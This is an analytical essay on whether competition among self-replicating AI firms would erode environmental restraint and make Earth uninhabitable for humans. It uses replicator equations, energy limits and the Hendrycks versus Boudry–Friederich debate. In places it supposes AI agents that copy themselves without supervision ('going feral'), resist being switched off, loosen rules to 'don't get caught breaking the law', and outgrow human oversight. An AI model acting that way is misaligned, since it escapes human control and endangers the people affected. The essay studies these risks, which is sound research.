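# Competitive selection against environmental restraint among self-replicating AI firms

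## The argument that competition removes environmental restraint

An AI firm is an economic actor run by AI that can use its earnings to copy itself or found new firms. According to one argument about the long-run risks of AI, a world with many such firms would gradually lose the physical conditions that humans need to live, even if no firm attacked anybody and no single AI seized power. Protecting air, water and farmland costs money that a firm could otherwise spend on growth. Firms that pay for this protection therefore make up a shrinking share of the economy, and environmental protection declines as a result.

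Suppose two AI firms run data centers on the same river. They sell the same service at the same price, and each spends all its profit on building copies of itself. The first firm cools its waste water before releasing it and builds only on land that nobody farms. The second releases the water hot and builds on the cheapest flat land, which is mostly farmland. Chillers and awkward sites cost money, so the first firm takes a little longer to pay for each copy. Each copy keeps the policies of the firm that built it. After enough rounds of copying, nearly all the data centers on the river descend from the second firm, the water is too warm for fish, and the fields are gone. This happens even though the first firm never goes bankrupt or changes its policy, and it may grow the whole time.

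The first firm practices restraint, which means spending resources or giving up gains to protect habitability. Habitability means the physical conditions, such as temperature, air, water and food, that biological humans need to survive. The general argument has seven premises.

1. Many AI firms exist that copy themselves, and none of them controls the rest.
2. The firms differ in how much restraint they practice.
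3. Copies inherit their parent's level of restraint, at least roughly.
4. Restraint slows growth. A firm that practices it loses some fraction of its growth rate, the restraint cost (c).
5. Everyone who depends on the same air, water and land shares the damage from unrestrained growth, and the damage eventually becomes large enough to kill.
6. Competition lasts long enough for small differences in growth to add up.
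7. Nobody stops the process, whether by making restraint compulsory or by making its absence expensive.

The conclusion is that restraint shrinks to a negligible part of the economy, habitability falls below what humans need to survive, and biological humans die out while the firms continue to operate. Most of the premises support only the first of these claims. The step to human extinction depends on premise 5, which is as much a claim about physics and biology as about economics. Someone could accept all the other premises and still reject it.

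| Part of the argument | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 (many firms) and premise 7 (nobody stops it) | Whether selection or consolidation comes first |
| Premises 2 and 3 (difference and inheritance) | Whether AI firms would evolve by natural selection; How strongly competition selects among companies and AI agents today |
| Premise 4 (restraint slows growth) | How a small cost of restraint shrinks a firm's share; Whether restrained agents can match the growth of unrestrained ones; Whether competition favors patient agents and whether patience protects the environment |
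| Premise 5 (shared, lethal damage) | Biological populations that evolve toward extinction; Selection at a space frontier without property rights |
| Premise 6 (competition lasts, and leaves little to spare) | Why copyable workers could bring back a subsistence economy; The fall in human birth rates as a challenge to Malthusian predictions |
| The conclusion about humans | Whether an economy of emulated minds would leave room for biological humans |

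The argument goes back to 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson described a race to settle space. As Assadi summarizes it in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, agents that want resources for anything besides further expansion lose this race. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that competition among copyable minds could eliminate everything people value, and that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could prevent it. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, came very close to the present version of the argument by suggesting that AIs with no duty to respect human life and property might beat the AIs that protect humanity, and then recycle human settlements as raw material. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" described many such races, from arms spending to overpopulation, as cases where competitors give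 up something they value to gain an edge and end up no further ahead. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied evolutionary theory to AI agents and predicted selfish ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asked whether good values are inherently at a disadvantage when competing with values focused only on growth. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

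### Selection and the commons

Selection is a change in the makeup of a population that occurs because some inherited traits lead to faster growth or better survival. The inheritance doesn't have to be genetic. Premises 2, 3 and 4 provide the conditions for selection, which are difference, inheritance and unequal growth. In the river example, these conditions were enough to change the population of data centers even though no data center changed its behavior.

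Imitation can speed up the loss of restraint. In a later article for Econlib, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described how one selfish user spoils a shared resource in two stages. First the selfish user pulls ahead, and then some of the decent users see that they are losing and become selfish too. Bostrom adds that competitors who foresee being overtaken may drop habits that put them at a disadvantage before anyone overtakes them. So if firms can copy one another's policies, restraint would probably last no longer than it would under inheritance alone, at least where nothing rewards restrained firms.

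*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a commons, a resource open to many users, where each user gains from taking and all share the damage. Hardin's example is a pasture open to every herdsman. Adding one more animal brings its owner a gain of nearly +1, since the owner keeps the whole sale price. The extra grazing does harm of about −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so with a hundred of them the owner bears about a hundredth. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. The same reasoning applies to pollution, where users put something into the commons, such as waste heat into water, instead of taking something out. Because air and rivers mostly cannot be fenced and owned as a pasture can, Hardin wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. Hardin's general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority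 of the people affected." Hardin rejected voluntary taxes because they would favor people without a conscience.

The slides *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory* reproduce Alexander's numerical example of a similar case, in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together the farms eliminate their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. An owner who then switches off their filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. If the farms reinvest their profits in new farms, the owner without a filter also expands faster, which turns the commons problem into a selection problem.

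Users of a commons sometimes preserve it without a government. Assadi counters Hardin with the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented such communities. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions and moved over by one spot each day. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. Premise 7 can therefore fail in a world with no central authority, which makes it weaker than Hardin's story suggests. But the fishers lived off the fish they were protecting, and they could easily see when someone took another's spot. It is much less clear that AI firms would have a comparable stake in keeping the planet habitable for humans.

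Assadi lists three things that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each community ignore its rivals and live as it likes. A defensive advantage would protect most of what people might lose to competition, such as leisure or art. It would do much less to protect habitability, because a community that no army can enter still shares an atmosphere with everyone else, unless it can afford to live in a sealed habitat.

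### Malthus and the physical limits

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that population, left unchecked, outgrows the food supply. When wages rise above what a family needs, more children survive. The extra workers compete for the same land, and wages fall again. Population stops growing when the typical worker earns just enough to survive and raise a replacement. An economy in that state is called Malthusian. Average income can rise only while output grows faster than population. As Bostrom points out, output has long grown faster partly because humans reproduce slowly, and software that can copy itself doesn't need years to mature.

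A firm pays for environmental restraint out of its surplus. For example, a firm that earns 20 percent more than it needs to replace its worn-out machines could spend 2 percent on cooling its waste water and still grow, though more slowly than its rivals. If copying continues until the typical firm earns just enough to replace its machines, a firm that spends the same 2 percent can no longer replace all of its own, and its line shrinks in absolute numbers. Restraint can therefore survive for a long time as a small share of a growing economy, but it disappears once the economy becomes Malthusian.

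Heat gives the cleanest estimate of how much growth the planet could take, because practically all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat and no filter can remove it. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. As an illustration rather than a forecast, if energy use doubled ten times, it would reach about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight, and the planet would have to warm by some 10 °C to radiate the extra heat away. Two or three more doublings would bring the average surface temperature above 60 °C. The first ten doublings would take 250 years if energy use doubled every 25 years, but only 20 years if it doubled every two.

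The estimate leaves out climate feedbacks. It also assumes that the energy comes from nuclear reactors or from orbit, since solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Firms might also move their heaviest work into space. If moving were cheaper than staying, premise 4 would fail for heat, and the argument would have to rest on other kinds of damage.

### Why no firm has to want the harm

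Hardin's herdsman has no grudge against his neighbors, and the second firm on the river need not even know that anyone eats the fish. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behavior that spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. He compares this to successful companies that pollute under competitive pressure. Carlsmith suggests that agents who reflect less might even have an advantage, because they never stop to ask whether a profitable strategy is a terrible one.

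Finding that no AI firm is malicious, or that most are considerate, would therefore be weak evidence of safety, because the outcome depends on whether a less considerate minority exists and can outgrow the rest. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too gloomy because his essay seems to assume complete selfishness, and that niceness can win if people are only 95 percent selfish. This may well be right about how people choose, but the selection argument makes no assumption about the average firm. If 95 firms in 100 practice restraint at the start and nothing else changes, the other five would just take longer to dominate. Niceness helps if it changes the payoffs, for instance if considerate firms refuse to trade with polluters and the refusal costs the polluters more than restraint would. That would break premise 4 or premise 7, and it is a better hope than good character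 alone.

### Why humans can die out while the firms thrive

Without restraint, Hardin's herdsmen are all ruined, and so are Alexander's fish farmers. That gives them a reason to agree on rules, because earning $700 a month is better than earning nothing. AI firms need electricity, spare parts and some way to shed heat, and a hot river raises their cooling bills, so they have some interest in a temperate planet. But they don't need crops, drinking water or breathable air. Conditions may become lethal for humans long before they become ruinous for machines, and in between the firms have no common interest in stopping. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the work by Müller and colleagues, presents the broader concern that because AI systems and people draw on the same resources, an efficient self-replicating system will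 sooner or later divert some that people cannot live without.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. The losers may run out of resources and die, or they may live on, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking fraction of a growing total. Humans with secure property might hope for the second outcome, but damage to the shared environment makes it hard to sustain. Humans could die while still legally owning everything they had, just as a farmer whose land is never seized still loses the harvest when the air is too hot.

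Alexander named four things that have so far kept such races from reaching their endpoint: spare resources, physical limits such as slow human reproduction, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Self-copying removes the limit on reproduction and threatens to use up the spare resources. A firm that sells to people has a strong reason today to keep them alive, because it loses sales when its customers die. That reason weakens as firms come to trade mainly with each other. If humans made up 1 percent of a firm's sales, losing them all would cost it about 1 percent of its revenue, and protecting them might cost more.

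Human owners might restrain AI firms where custom no longer does. Carlsmith expects human labor to become hopelessly uncompetitive but describes a future in which AI systems earn money and fight wars on people's behalf, with human values still directing the work. Such owners would presumably insist on breathable air. But Carlsmith also lists the need to protect frail biological humans among the possible handicaps of good values, and a human-owned firm that pays for clean air, like the first firm on the river, takes a little longer to make each copy of itself.

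## How a small cost of restraint shrinks a firm's share

The two kinds of data center on the river copied themselves at only slightly different speeds, yet nearly all the later ones descended from the faster kind. The amount of copying this takes depends mostly on the restraint cost, c, and is enormous when c is small. If restrained firms start with half the economy and c is 1 percent, they still hold about 42 percent of it when the economy uses the entire output of the Sun. With a restraint cost this small, most of the selection against restraint would have to happen after growth had ended.

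### The replicator equation for two kinds of firm

Let A be the combined output of all restrained firms and B the combined output of all unrestrained ones. Unrestrained firms grow at the rate g, and restrained firms lose the fraction c of that rate. Writing dA/dt for the speed at which A changes, this gives

dB/dt = gB

dA/dt = g(1 − c)A

If g is 10 percent a year and c is 10 percent, the rivals grow by 10 percent a year and the restrained firms by 9 percent.

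c is a fraction of growth, not of revenue. A firm with a 20 percent surplus and a 2 percent cooling bill gives up a tenth of its growth, so its c is 10 percent. If competition cut the surplus to 4 percent, the same bill would take half the firm's growth.

The restrained firms' share of the economy is x = A/(A + B). The quotient rule gives the speed at which x changes:

dx/dt = (B·dA/dt − A·dB/dt)/(A + B)²

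Substituting the two growth equations gives

dx/dt = [g(1 − c) − g]·AB/(A + B)² = −cg·x(1 − x)

This is the replicator equation for two types. In general, a type's share changes at a rate equal to the share times the difference between the type's growth rate and the average. Here the average is g(1 − cx). Subtracting it from the restrained type's growth rate, g(1 − c), leaves −cg(1 − x), and multiplying by the share x gives the line above. The factor x(1 − x) makes the decline fastest when the two types are equally common and slow when either is rare.

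*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) derives the equation for any number of types. It proves that if each type grows at its own constant rate, the share of the fastest one approaches 100 percent, and it shows that the average growth rate never falls as this happens. In the example with g and c both at 10 percent, an evenly split economy starts growing at 9.5 percent a year and speeds up toward 10 percent as restraint disappears, so someone watching only the growth figures would see an improvement.

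It is easier to work with the ratio of restrained to unrestrained output than with the share. Both kinds grow exponentially, so after a time t the ratio is

A/B = (A₀/B₀)·e^(−cgt)

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting outputs. In that time the rivals double D = gt/ln 2 times, which turns the formula into

A/B = (A₀/B₀)·2^(−cD)

The ratio of the restrained firms' size to their rivals' halves once every 1/c doublings of the rivals, regardless of the growth rate g. Faster growth only makes each halving take fewer years. At c = 10 percent, for example, the rivals double ten times and become 1,024 times as large, while the restrained firms double nine times and become 512 times as large.

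### Why shared damage cancels out

Suppose pollution now slows every firm. Hot rivers raise cooling bills, storms break equipment, and each firm's growth rate drops by the same amount h. Unrestrained firms grow at g − h and restrained firms at g(1 − c) − h. The gap is still cg, so the ratio falls as fast per year as before, however large h becomes. D then counts the doublings that the rivals would have had without the damage. Karev, Novozhilov and Berezovskaya (2009), in *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation*, note more generally that adding the same function of total population size to every type's growth rate leaves the replicator equation unchanged.

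Damage might instead slow all firms in proportion, for example by halving every firm's growth rate. The gap between their growth rates then halves too, so the ratio takes twice as many years to halve, but it still halves every 1/c doublings. Neither kind of damage gives the restrained firms any advantage.

Hardin's herdsman bears a hundredth of the harm from his extra animal, but each of his rivals bears an equal hundredth, so the harm doesn't change the ratio between them. It cancels out in the same way whether there are two firms or a hundred. A restrained firm that keeps the river cool helps its competitors exactly as much as it helps itself. The trend would reverse only if the damage fell more heavily on the firm that caused it, for example if a data center's hot outflow drifted back into its own intake.

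Shared damage can push the restrained firms into decline before their rivals. If damage lowers both groups' growth by 9.5 percentage points, the rivals go from growing 10 percent a year to growing 0.5 percent, while the restrained firms go from growing 9 percent to shrinking 0.5 percent.

Similarly, during the coronavirus pandemic, the Alpha variant grew in England while other lineages declined under the same lockdown (Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021, *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*). The Delta variant was later introduced repeatedly and rose to about 98 percent of samples. Epidemiologists model such takeovers with almost the same pair of equations. In *Evaluating the Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Mutation D614G on Transmissibility and Pathogenicity*, for instance, infections with the older form of the virus grow at a rate r and infections with the mutated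 form at r(1 + s). A virus is much simpler than a firm, but the case shows that a burden heavy enough to shrink most of a population need not stop selection within it.

### How many doublings there is room for

When restrained firms' share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, the ratio of their share to their rivals' share falls from 1 to 1/99, or about 6.63 halvings. If restraint reduces a firm's growth rate by a proportion c, this takes 663 doublings of the rivals at c = 1 percent, 66 at 10 percent and 13 at 50 percent.

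Available energy roughly limits the number of possible doublings. Figures in Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) and the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) support an estimate of roughly 20 terawatts for present energy use. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 13 doublings above present use, based on the sunlight strength and Earth radius in the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). The resolution also gives the Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 44 doublings above present use.

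The following table is an illustration, in which restrained firms start with half the economy.

| Restraint cost (c) | Doublings until their share is 1% | Share after 13 doublings (all sunlight reaching Earth) | Share after 44 doublings (the Sun's whole output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 663 | 48% | 42% |
| 5% | 133 | 39% | 18% |
| 10% | 66 | 29% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 13 | 1.1% | 0.00002% |

The table counts doublings of the rivals. The whole economy doubles slightly fewer times, but the difference is never more than one doubling.

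A cost of 50 percent would nearly eliminate restraint before the economy outgrew the sunlight reaching the Earth. A cost of 10 percent would need most of the growth that the Sun could support to do the same, and a cost of 1 percent would barely change the mix of firms. The argument therefore depends heavily on the real size of c, which is uncertain. Bostrom suggests that a population of copyable minds might double in days. At that speed, 44 doublings could pass within a year, but growth would still face the same limit, and the restrained firms would still end up with the shares in the last column.

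Efficiency gains can let output double more times than energy use. According to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, world GDP grew by 3.1 percent that year and energy demand by 1.3 percent. If that ratio held throughout, 44 doublings of energy use would allow about 104 doublings of output. A 1 percent cost of restraint would then reduce the restrained firm's share from 50 percent to 33 percent, and a 10 percent cost would reduce it to below 0.1 percent.

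These figures are probably too high. First, an invention that lets every existing machine do twice the work raises A and B by the same factor, so it cancels out, as shared damage does. Efficiency affects selection when halving each machine's power use leaves room for twice as many machines, because firms must then build the extra ones and restrained firms build more slowly. Second, the gains would have to continue to an absurd degree. After 60 doublings of output from efficiency alone, a unit of output would use about a billionth of a billionth of the energy it uses today.

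### Selection after growth stops

In the logistic equation, the usual textbook model of limited growth, firms' shares would stop changing once the energy runs out. Growth slows as a population approaches its maximum size and then stops, and selection stops too.

Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *The nest site lottery*, consider this a flaw in the equation, which in effect makes everybody immortal once the population is full. In their own model adults keep dying, and crowding reduces only the survival of newborns. Each death frees one nest site, and a newborn drawn at random from all the candidates takes it. A type that produces more candidates wins more of the draws. Its share, q, changes at the speed

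dq/dt = q·d·(L/L̄ − 1)

where d is the type's death rate, L is the number of candidates it produces per death, and L̄ is the population's average number of candidates per death.

For AI firms, the equivalent of a nest site could be a plot of land with a power connection. When a data center wears out, builders compete for its place. If restraint costs c = 1 percent, restrained firms can afford 99 bids for every 100 that an equal number of unrestrained firms make, so the ratio of restrained to unrestrained firms falls by about 1 percent with each replacement round. With one replacement per firm per year, the restrained firms' share would take about 460 years to fall from 50 percent to 1 percent. It would take about 9,200 years if data centers lasted 20 years, and about 38 years if firms replaced each other every month.

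Under the formula, a restrained firm can make up for fewer bids by lasting longer. L is the number of candidates per death, so a firm that makes 1 percent fewer bids but lasts 1 percent longer roughly holds its share. Careful cooling might have this effect if it also preserved the firm's own equipment.

A more basic objection is that a firm that owns its land, unlike a bird, can rebuild on the same plot without entering any lottery, if it can afford the new machines. If property were secure and every firm earned enough to replace what wore out, shares could stay fixed, much as the logistic equation predicts. Selection through turnover needs sites that change hands, or margins so thin that restrained firms cannot afford to replace their machines.

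### Falling shares and falling numbers

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted, which are dying out and becoming a smaller part of a growing whole. Roughly, the second applies while the economy is growing and the first applies after growth ends. At c = 10 percent, the restrained firms fall to 4.5 percent of the economy after their rivals double 44 times. But the restrained firms have doubled almost 40 times, and produce over 800 billion times as much as they did at the start. Bostrom doubts that the losers could keep stronger rivals from taking their property. Even if they could, he would count the outcome as a disaster, because the winners would have used up resources that could have served better purposes.

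When total output stops growing, a falling share also means falling numbers. In Argasinski and Broom's model, every type has a critical population size, above which its deaths outnumber its surviving newborns. This size is higher for more productive types, so more productive rivals can keep expanding after restrained firms stop replacing themselves. The number of restrained firms would therefore start to fall somewhat before total growth ended.

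Habitability, however, depends on the total amount of damage, and market shares can be a poor guide to that. Suppose today's 20 terawatts are split evenly between the two kinds of firm, c is 1 percent, and the restrained firms keep all their additional heat in orbit. After 11 doublings, the unrestrained firms release about 20,000 terawatts on the ground, enough for some 10 °C of warming, while the restrained firms still run 48 percent of the economy. Balbi and Lingam reach a similar timescale by a different method, estimating that energy use growing at about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, or about 14 doublings.

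In this example, the damage occurs when selection has hardly begun. When the cost of restraint is small, the danger comes less from restrained firms losing share than from unrestrained firms growing unchecked. Restrained firms' share still matters for premise 7, because with 48 percent of the world's output they could probably police the others or pay them to change, which would be much harder with 4.5 percent.

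### Costs that do not grow with the firm

So far we have assumed that restraint reduces growth by the same fraction for a firm of any size. This is roughly true of chillers, because every new data center needs its own. Designing a better chiller is different, because the firm pays once and every later copy can use the design.

Suppose a restrained firm pays a fixed amount F each year, so that its output A grows by gA − F. If F takes 10 percent of the firm's growth at first, it takes 5 percent once the firm has doubled and 2.5 percent after another doubling. The firm's output falls behind what it would have been without the cost, but never by more than 10 percent. Restrained firms that started with half the economy would therefore settle at about 47 percent. A proportional cost that stayed at 10 percent of growth would instead shrink their share toward zero.

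The long-run cost of restraint therefore depends on what protection requires. Shared research and monitoring would cost restrained firms little in the long run, while equipment and land for each site would cost them a great deal. A fixed cost also becomes proportional again if every copy is a separate firm that has to pay it. A fixed cost can also keep new firms small, because a firm shrinks if F exceeds its entire growth.

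### How a rare variant takes over

The replicator equation does not introduce new types of firm, so if every firm practices restraint (x = 1), dx/dt is zero and restraint lasts forever. But this equilibrium is unstable. In Argasinski and Broom's model, a rare newcomer can invade a full population whenever it produces more candidates per death than the residents do. Any positive c gives an unrestrained firm that advantage if its machines last as long as the residents' machines.

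Bostrom thinks that encryption and repeated checking could nearly eliminate copying errors. He expects new kinds of agents to appear anyway, as agents learn, receive upgrades, or combine modules in new ways. He concludes that preventing all of them might require a completely static society.

Starting small delays a takeover less than one might expect. An unrestrained firm with a millionth of the economy needs the ratio to halve about 20 times before it reaches half, and one with a billionth needs about 30. At c = 10 percent, however, 20 halvings take 200 doublings. The Sun could power only 44, which would raise the newcomer's share from one millionth to about 21 millionths. In a full economy with yearly replacement and open bidding for sites, the same newcomer would need roughly 130 years to reach half and about 45 more to reach 99 percent, unless bad luck wiped it out while it was still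 small.

This assumes that a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on how common its type is. Bratus and colleagues also analyze a case in which each type's growth rate is proportional to its share, as might happen if firms traded mainly with others that followed the same rules. The type with the largest product of growth coefficient and starting share then wins. At c = 10 percent, restrained firms would win if they began with more than about 53 percent of the economy, and a lone unrestrained newcomer would fail to spread because it would have almost no one to trade with. A boycott of polluters could create these conditions, as long as the restrained majority kept its members from buying from polluters that offered lower prices.

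## Whether AI firms would evolve by natural selection

The replicator equation assumes that every copy of a restrained firm is also restrained. Inheritance is this reliable in bacteria, whose offspring carry the same genes, but a firm's owners can quickly rewrite its policies. AI firms would probably still evolve by natural selection, because the conditions for it are easy to meet. Since 2023, most of the dispute has been about who would choose which AI systems get copied, and whether human choosers would keep the results safe.

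### What AI firms could inherit

Hendrycks takes the three conditions for selection (difference, inheritance and unequal growth) from the biologist Richard Lewontin. He also gives a more precise version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, for a trait Z in a population with discrete generations. Z must vary, the variation must carry over to the next generation, and Z must covary with the amount of information that individuals leave behind, partly because Z affects that amount.

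If Z is restraint, the covariance could be positive for a while even though restraint slows growth. For example, if restrained firms happen to employ better chip designers, they might outgrow their rivals despite paying for chillers, and restraint would spread. At c = 1 percent, a design advantage worth 2 percent of growth would be enough.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), tools, code and policies as things that AI agents might pass on. A firm could also pass on its charter and its habits. Here is how each might work for the data centers on the river:

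| What a copy inherits | How it could carry restraint | How restraint could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A trained reluctance to damage rivers | Retraining, or a switch to another model |
| Prompts and memories | A standing instruction to cool waste water | Someone deletes a line |
| Code | Purchasing software that rejects farmland | A software update |
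| Charter | A rule that binds every subsidiary | An amendment, or a new firm outside the charter |
| Business practices | A habit of building on awkward sites | Imitation of a more profitable rival |

Many firms might rent the same model from one supplier. Their weights would then be identical, and any difference in restraint would have to come from the factors in the other rows of the table. The supplier could also make all the firms more or less careful with a single update, without any selection among them.

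Selection could also act on firms that grow for centuries without founding other firms. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to show that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce, as long as their traits affect how they fare in their environment. A company that builds data centers gains share in the same way whether it keeps them or spins them off as new firms.

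### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks expects many AI agents to exist, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New agents will resemble older ones because developers customize existing models, agents imitate other agents, and even models trained from scratch reuse earlier designs and data. Some agents will also spread faster than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off. Together, these patterns would satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

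Hendrycks then argues that agents with less oversight and looser rules would spread. Companies that let AI make more of their decisions undercut companies that keep humans checking everything, so oversight shrinks. Some companies also loosen the rules they give their agents, for example from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law." An agent with the looser rule may rarely break the law, but it has every option the law-abiding agent has, and occasionally a more profitable one. The same reasoning applies to environmental restraint. A firm that may drain an aquifer whenever the profit exceeds the fine has every option open to a firm that may never do so, and can also make that profit.

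Evolution sometimes produces altruism, but Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Animals return favors when they gain from the exchange, but very capable AIs would gain little from humans. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives, and humans are not relatives of AIs. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He thinks this could happen quickly, because the pace of evolution depends on how fast new generations appear, and developers can produce new versions of an AI much faster than animals can reproduce.

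The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen wanted one that included two simple assumptions. First, at least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. Second, people can give AIs contracts that reward good work, as they do with human workers, and can stop investing in AIs that shirk.

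It is easy to add a version of Cowen's first assumption to the equations for two kinds of firm. As an illustration, suppose human customers prefer restrained firms, and that this preference would raise a restrained firm's growth by a fraction b if all its customers were human. If humans account for only a fraction s of sales, restrained firms grow at the rate

g(1 − c + bs)

and they gain share as long as bs is larger than c. With c at 10 percent and b at 20 percent, restraint spreads while humans make more than half of all purchases and declines once they make less. So Cowen may well be right about the early days without this telling us much about an economy in which AI firms trade mainly with each other.

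The illustration also favors Cowen's argument by assuming that customers care how a firm treats rivers. In his own examples, GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney, people chose the product because they liked it.

### Selection by humans as domestication

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the most developed reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think those conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as a matter of degree. In the most Darwinian cases, copying is accurate but imperfect, changes are mostly small, traits pass only from parent to offspring, and nobody chooses which variants survive. AI development differs in nearly every respect. Engineers redesign whole systems at once, borrow ideas from competitors, and choose what to release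 with some idea of what it will do.

Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction humans control. Dog breeders have often selected for meekness, and they kill dogs that attack people or keep them from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, just as wild animals do, but the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and outcompeted other models. People generally want AI systems that obey.

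Hendrycks had discussed this objection in an appendix. In his view, the people who choose are under competitive pressure, so they choose whatever keeps them competitive, and it makes little difference whether we call this natural or artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that safety has often improved under competition. Airlines, which are strictly regulated, compete on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

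I don't think aviation is a good guide to restraint, though.

Customers can select for safe products while selecting against environmental restraint. Airline passengers have a strong reason to pay for safety because they could die in a crash. Someone who buys cheap computing from a data center that damages a river gets the whole discount but bears only a tiny part of the damage.

Obedience doesn't guarantee restraint either. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of mammalian biomass. Breeders made cattle docile, yet pasture has replaced wild habitat. An obedient AI firm whose owner asks only for growth could do similar damage. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe," since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that AIs will come to crave power, but the argument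 about restraint doesn't depend on that.

Boudry and Friederich do agree that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. They call this "going feral," as when a domestic animal escapes and chooses its own mates. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, confirms that domestication is not always a one-way process.

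An AI firm that spends its own earnings on copies without asking anyone is already feral by this definition. Boudry and Friederich add that even feral AIs might avoid blind evolution, because intelligent agents could plan their own development. But a firm can plan only its own lineage. If one firm decides that all its descendants will practice restraint, that won't slow a rival that has decided otherwise.

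### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues took up the same question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

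In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses the examples given by Müller and colleagues. Tierra is a digital ecosystem, sealed off from the outside world, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations it has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, that nobody designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a newer system, improves coding agents by picking one from an archive, having a language model write a modified version, and testing the result. Müller and colleagues think such methods are gradually becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because humans chose the coding problems used as tests, and an agent's score on them largely determines whether it has offspring.

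AI could also evolve in ways that are mostly unavailable to animals. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work, but according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for beneficial mutations. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and *Instrumental succession* (2026) compares it to the way language models learn human habits of speech from their training text. An AI firm that learned that farmland is the cheapest place to build could pass that knowledge on to the copies it founded.

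A language model could also predict which functions would help it survive and replicate, then find existing code for them and build it in, according to an article in Stuff. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes from other bacteria.

Boudry and Friederich consider borrowing a reason for doubt, since natural selection weakens when innovations pass freely between lineages. But borrowing could strengthen selection against restraint. If restrained firms have better chip designers, their chips can offset the disadvantage of restraint, but that advantage disappears if rivals can copy the chips within weeks. Firms that copy everything useful from each other end up differing mainly in what some refuse to copy on principle. Borrowing would help restraint mainly where it lowers c, for example if a better chiller design spread to every firm that wanted one.

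### The dispute over human control

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Breeders selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which left human control intact. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and human control depends on humans having more of that ability than the AI. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program has no bank account and can't order another copy of itself, so the example is weak evidence about AI firms.

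The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to attack computers. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry sees these people as many breeders, and he expects their different tastes to produce many different kinds of AI, as happened with dogs.

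This may be right about personality, but dog breeders were free to want different things because a slow-growing breed didn't put its owner out of business. The owners of AI firms may disagree about everything else and still all need their firms to grow, and the argument requires only that they share this preference.

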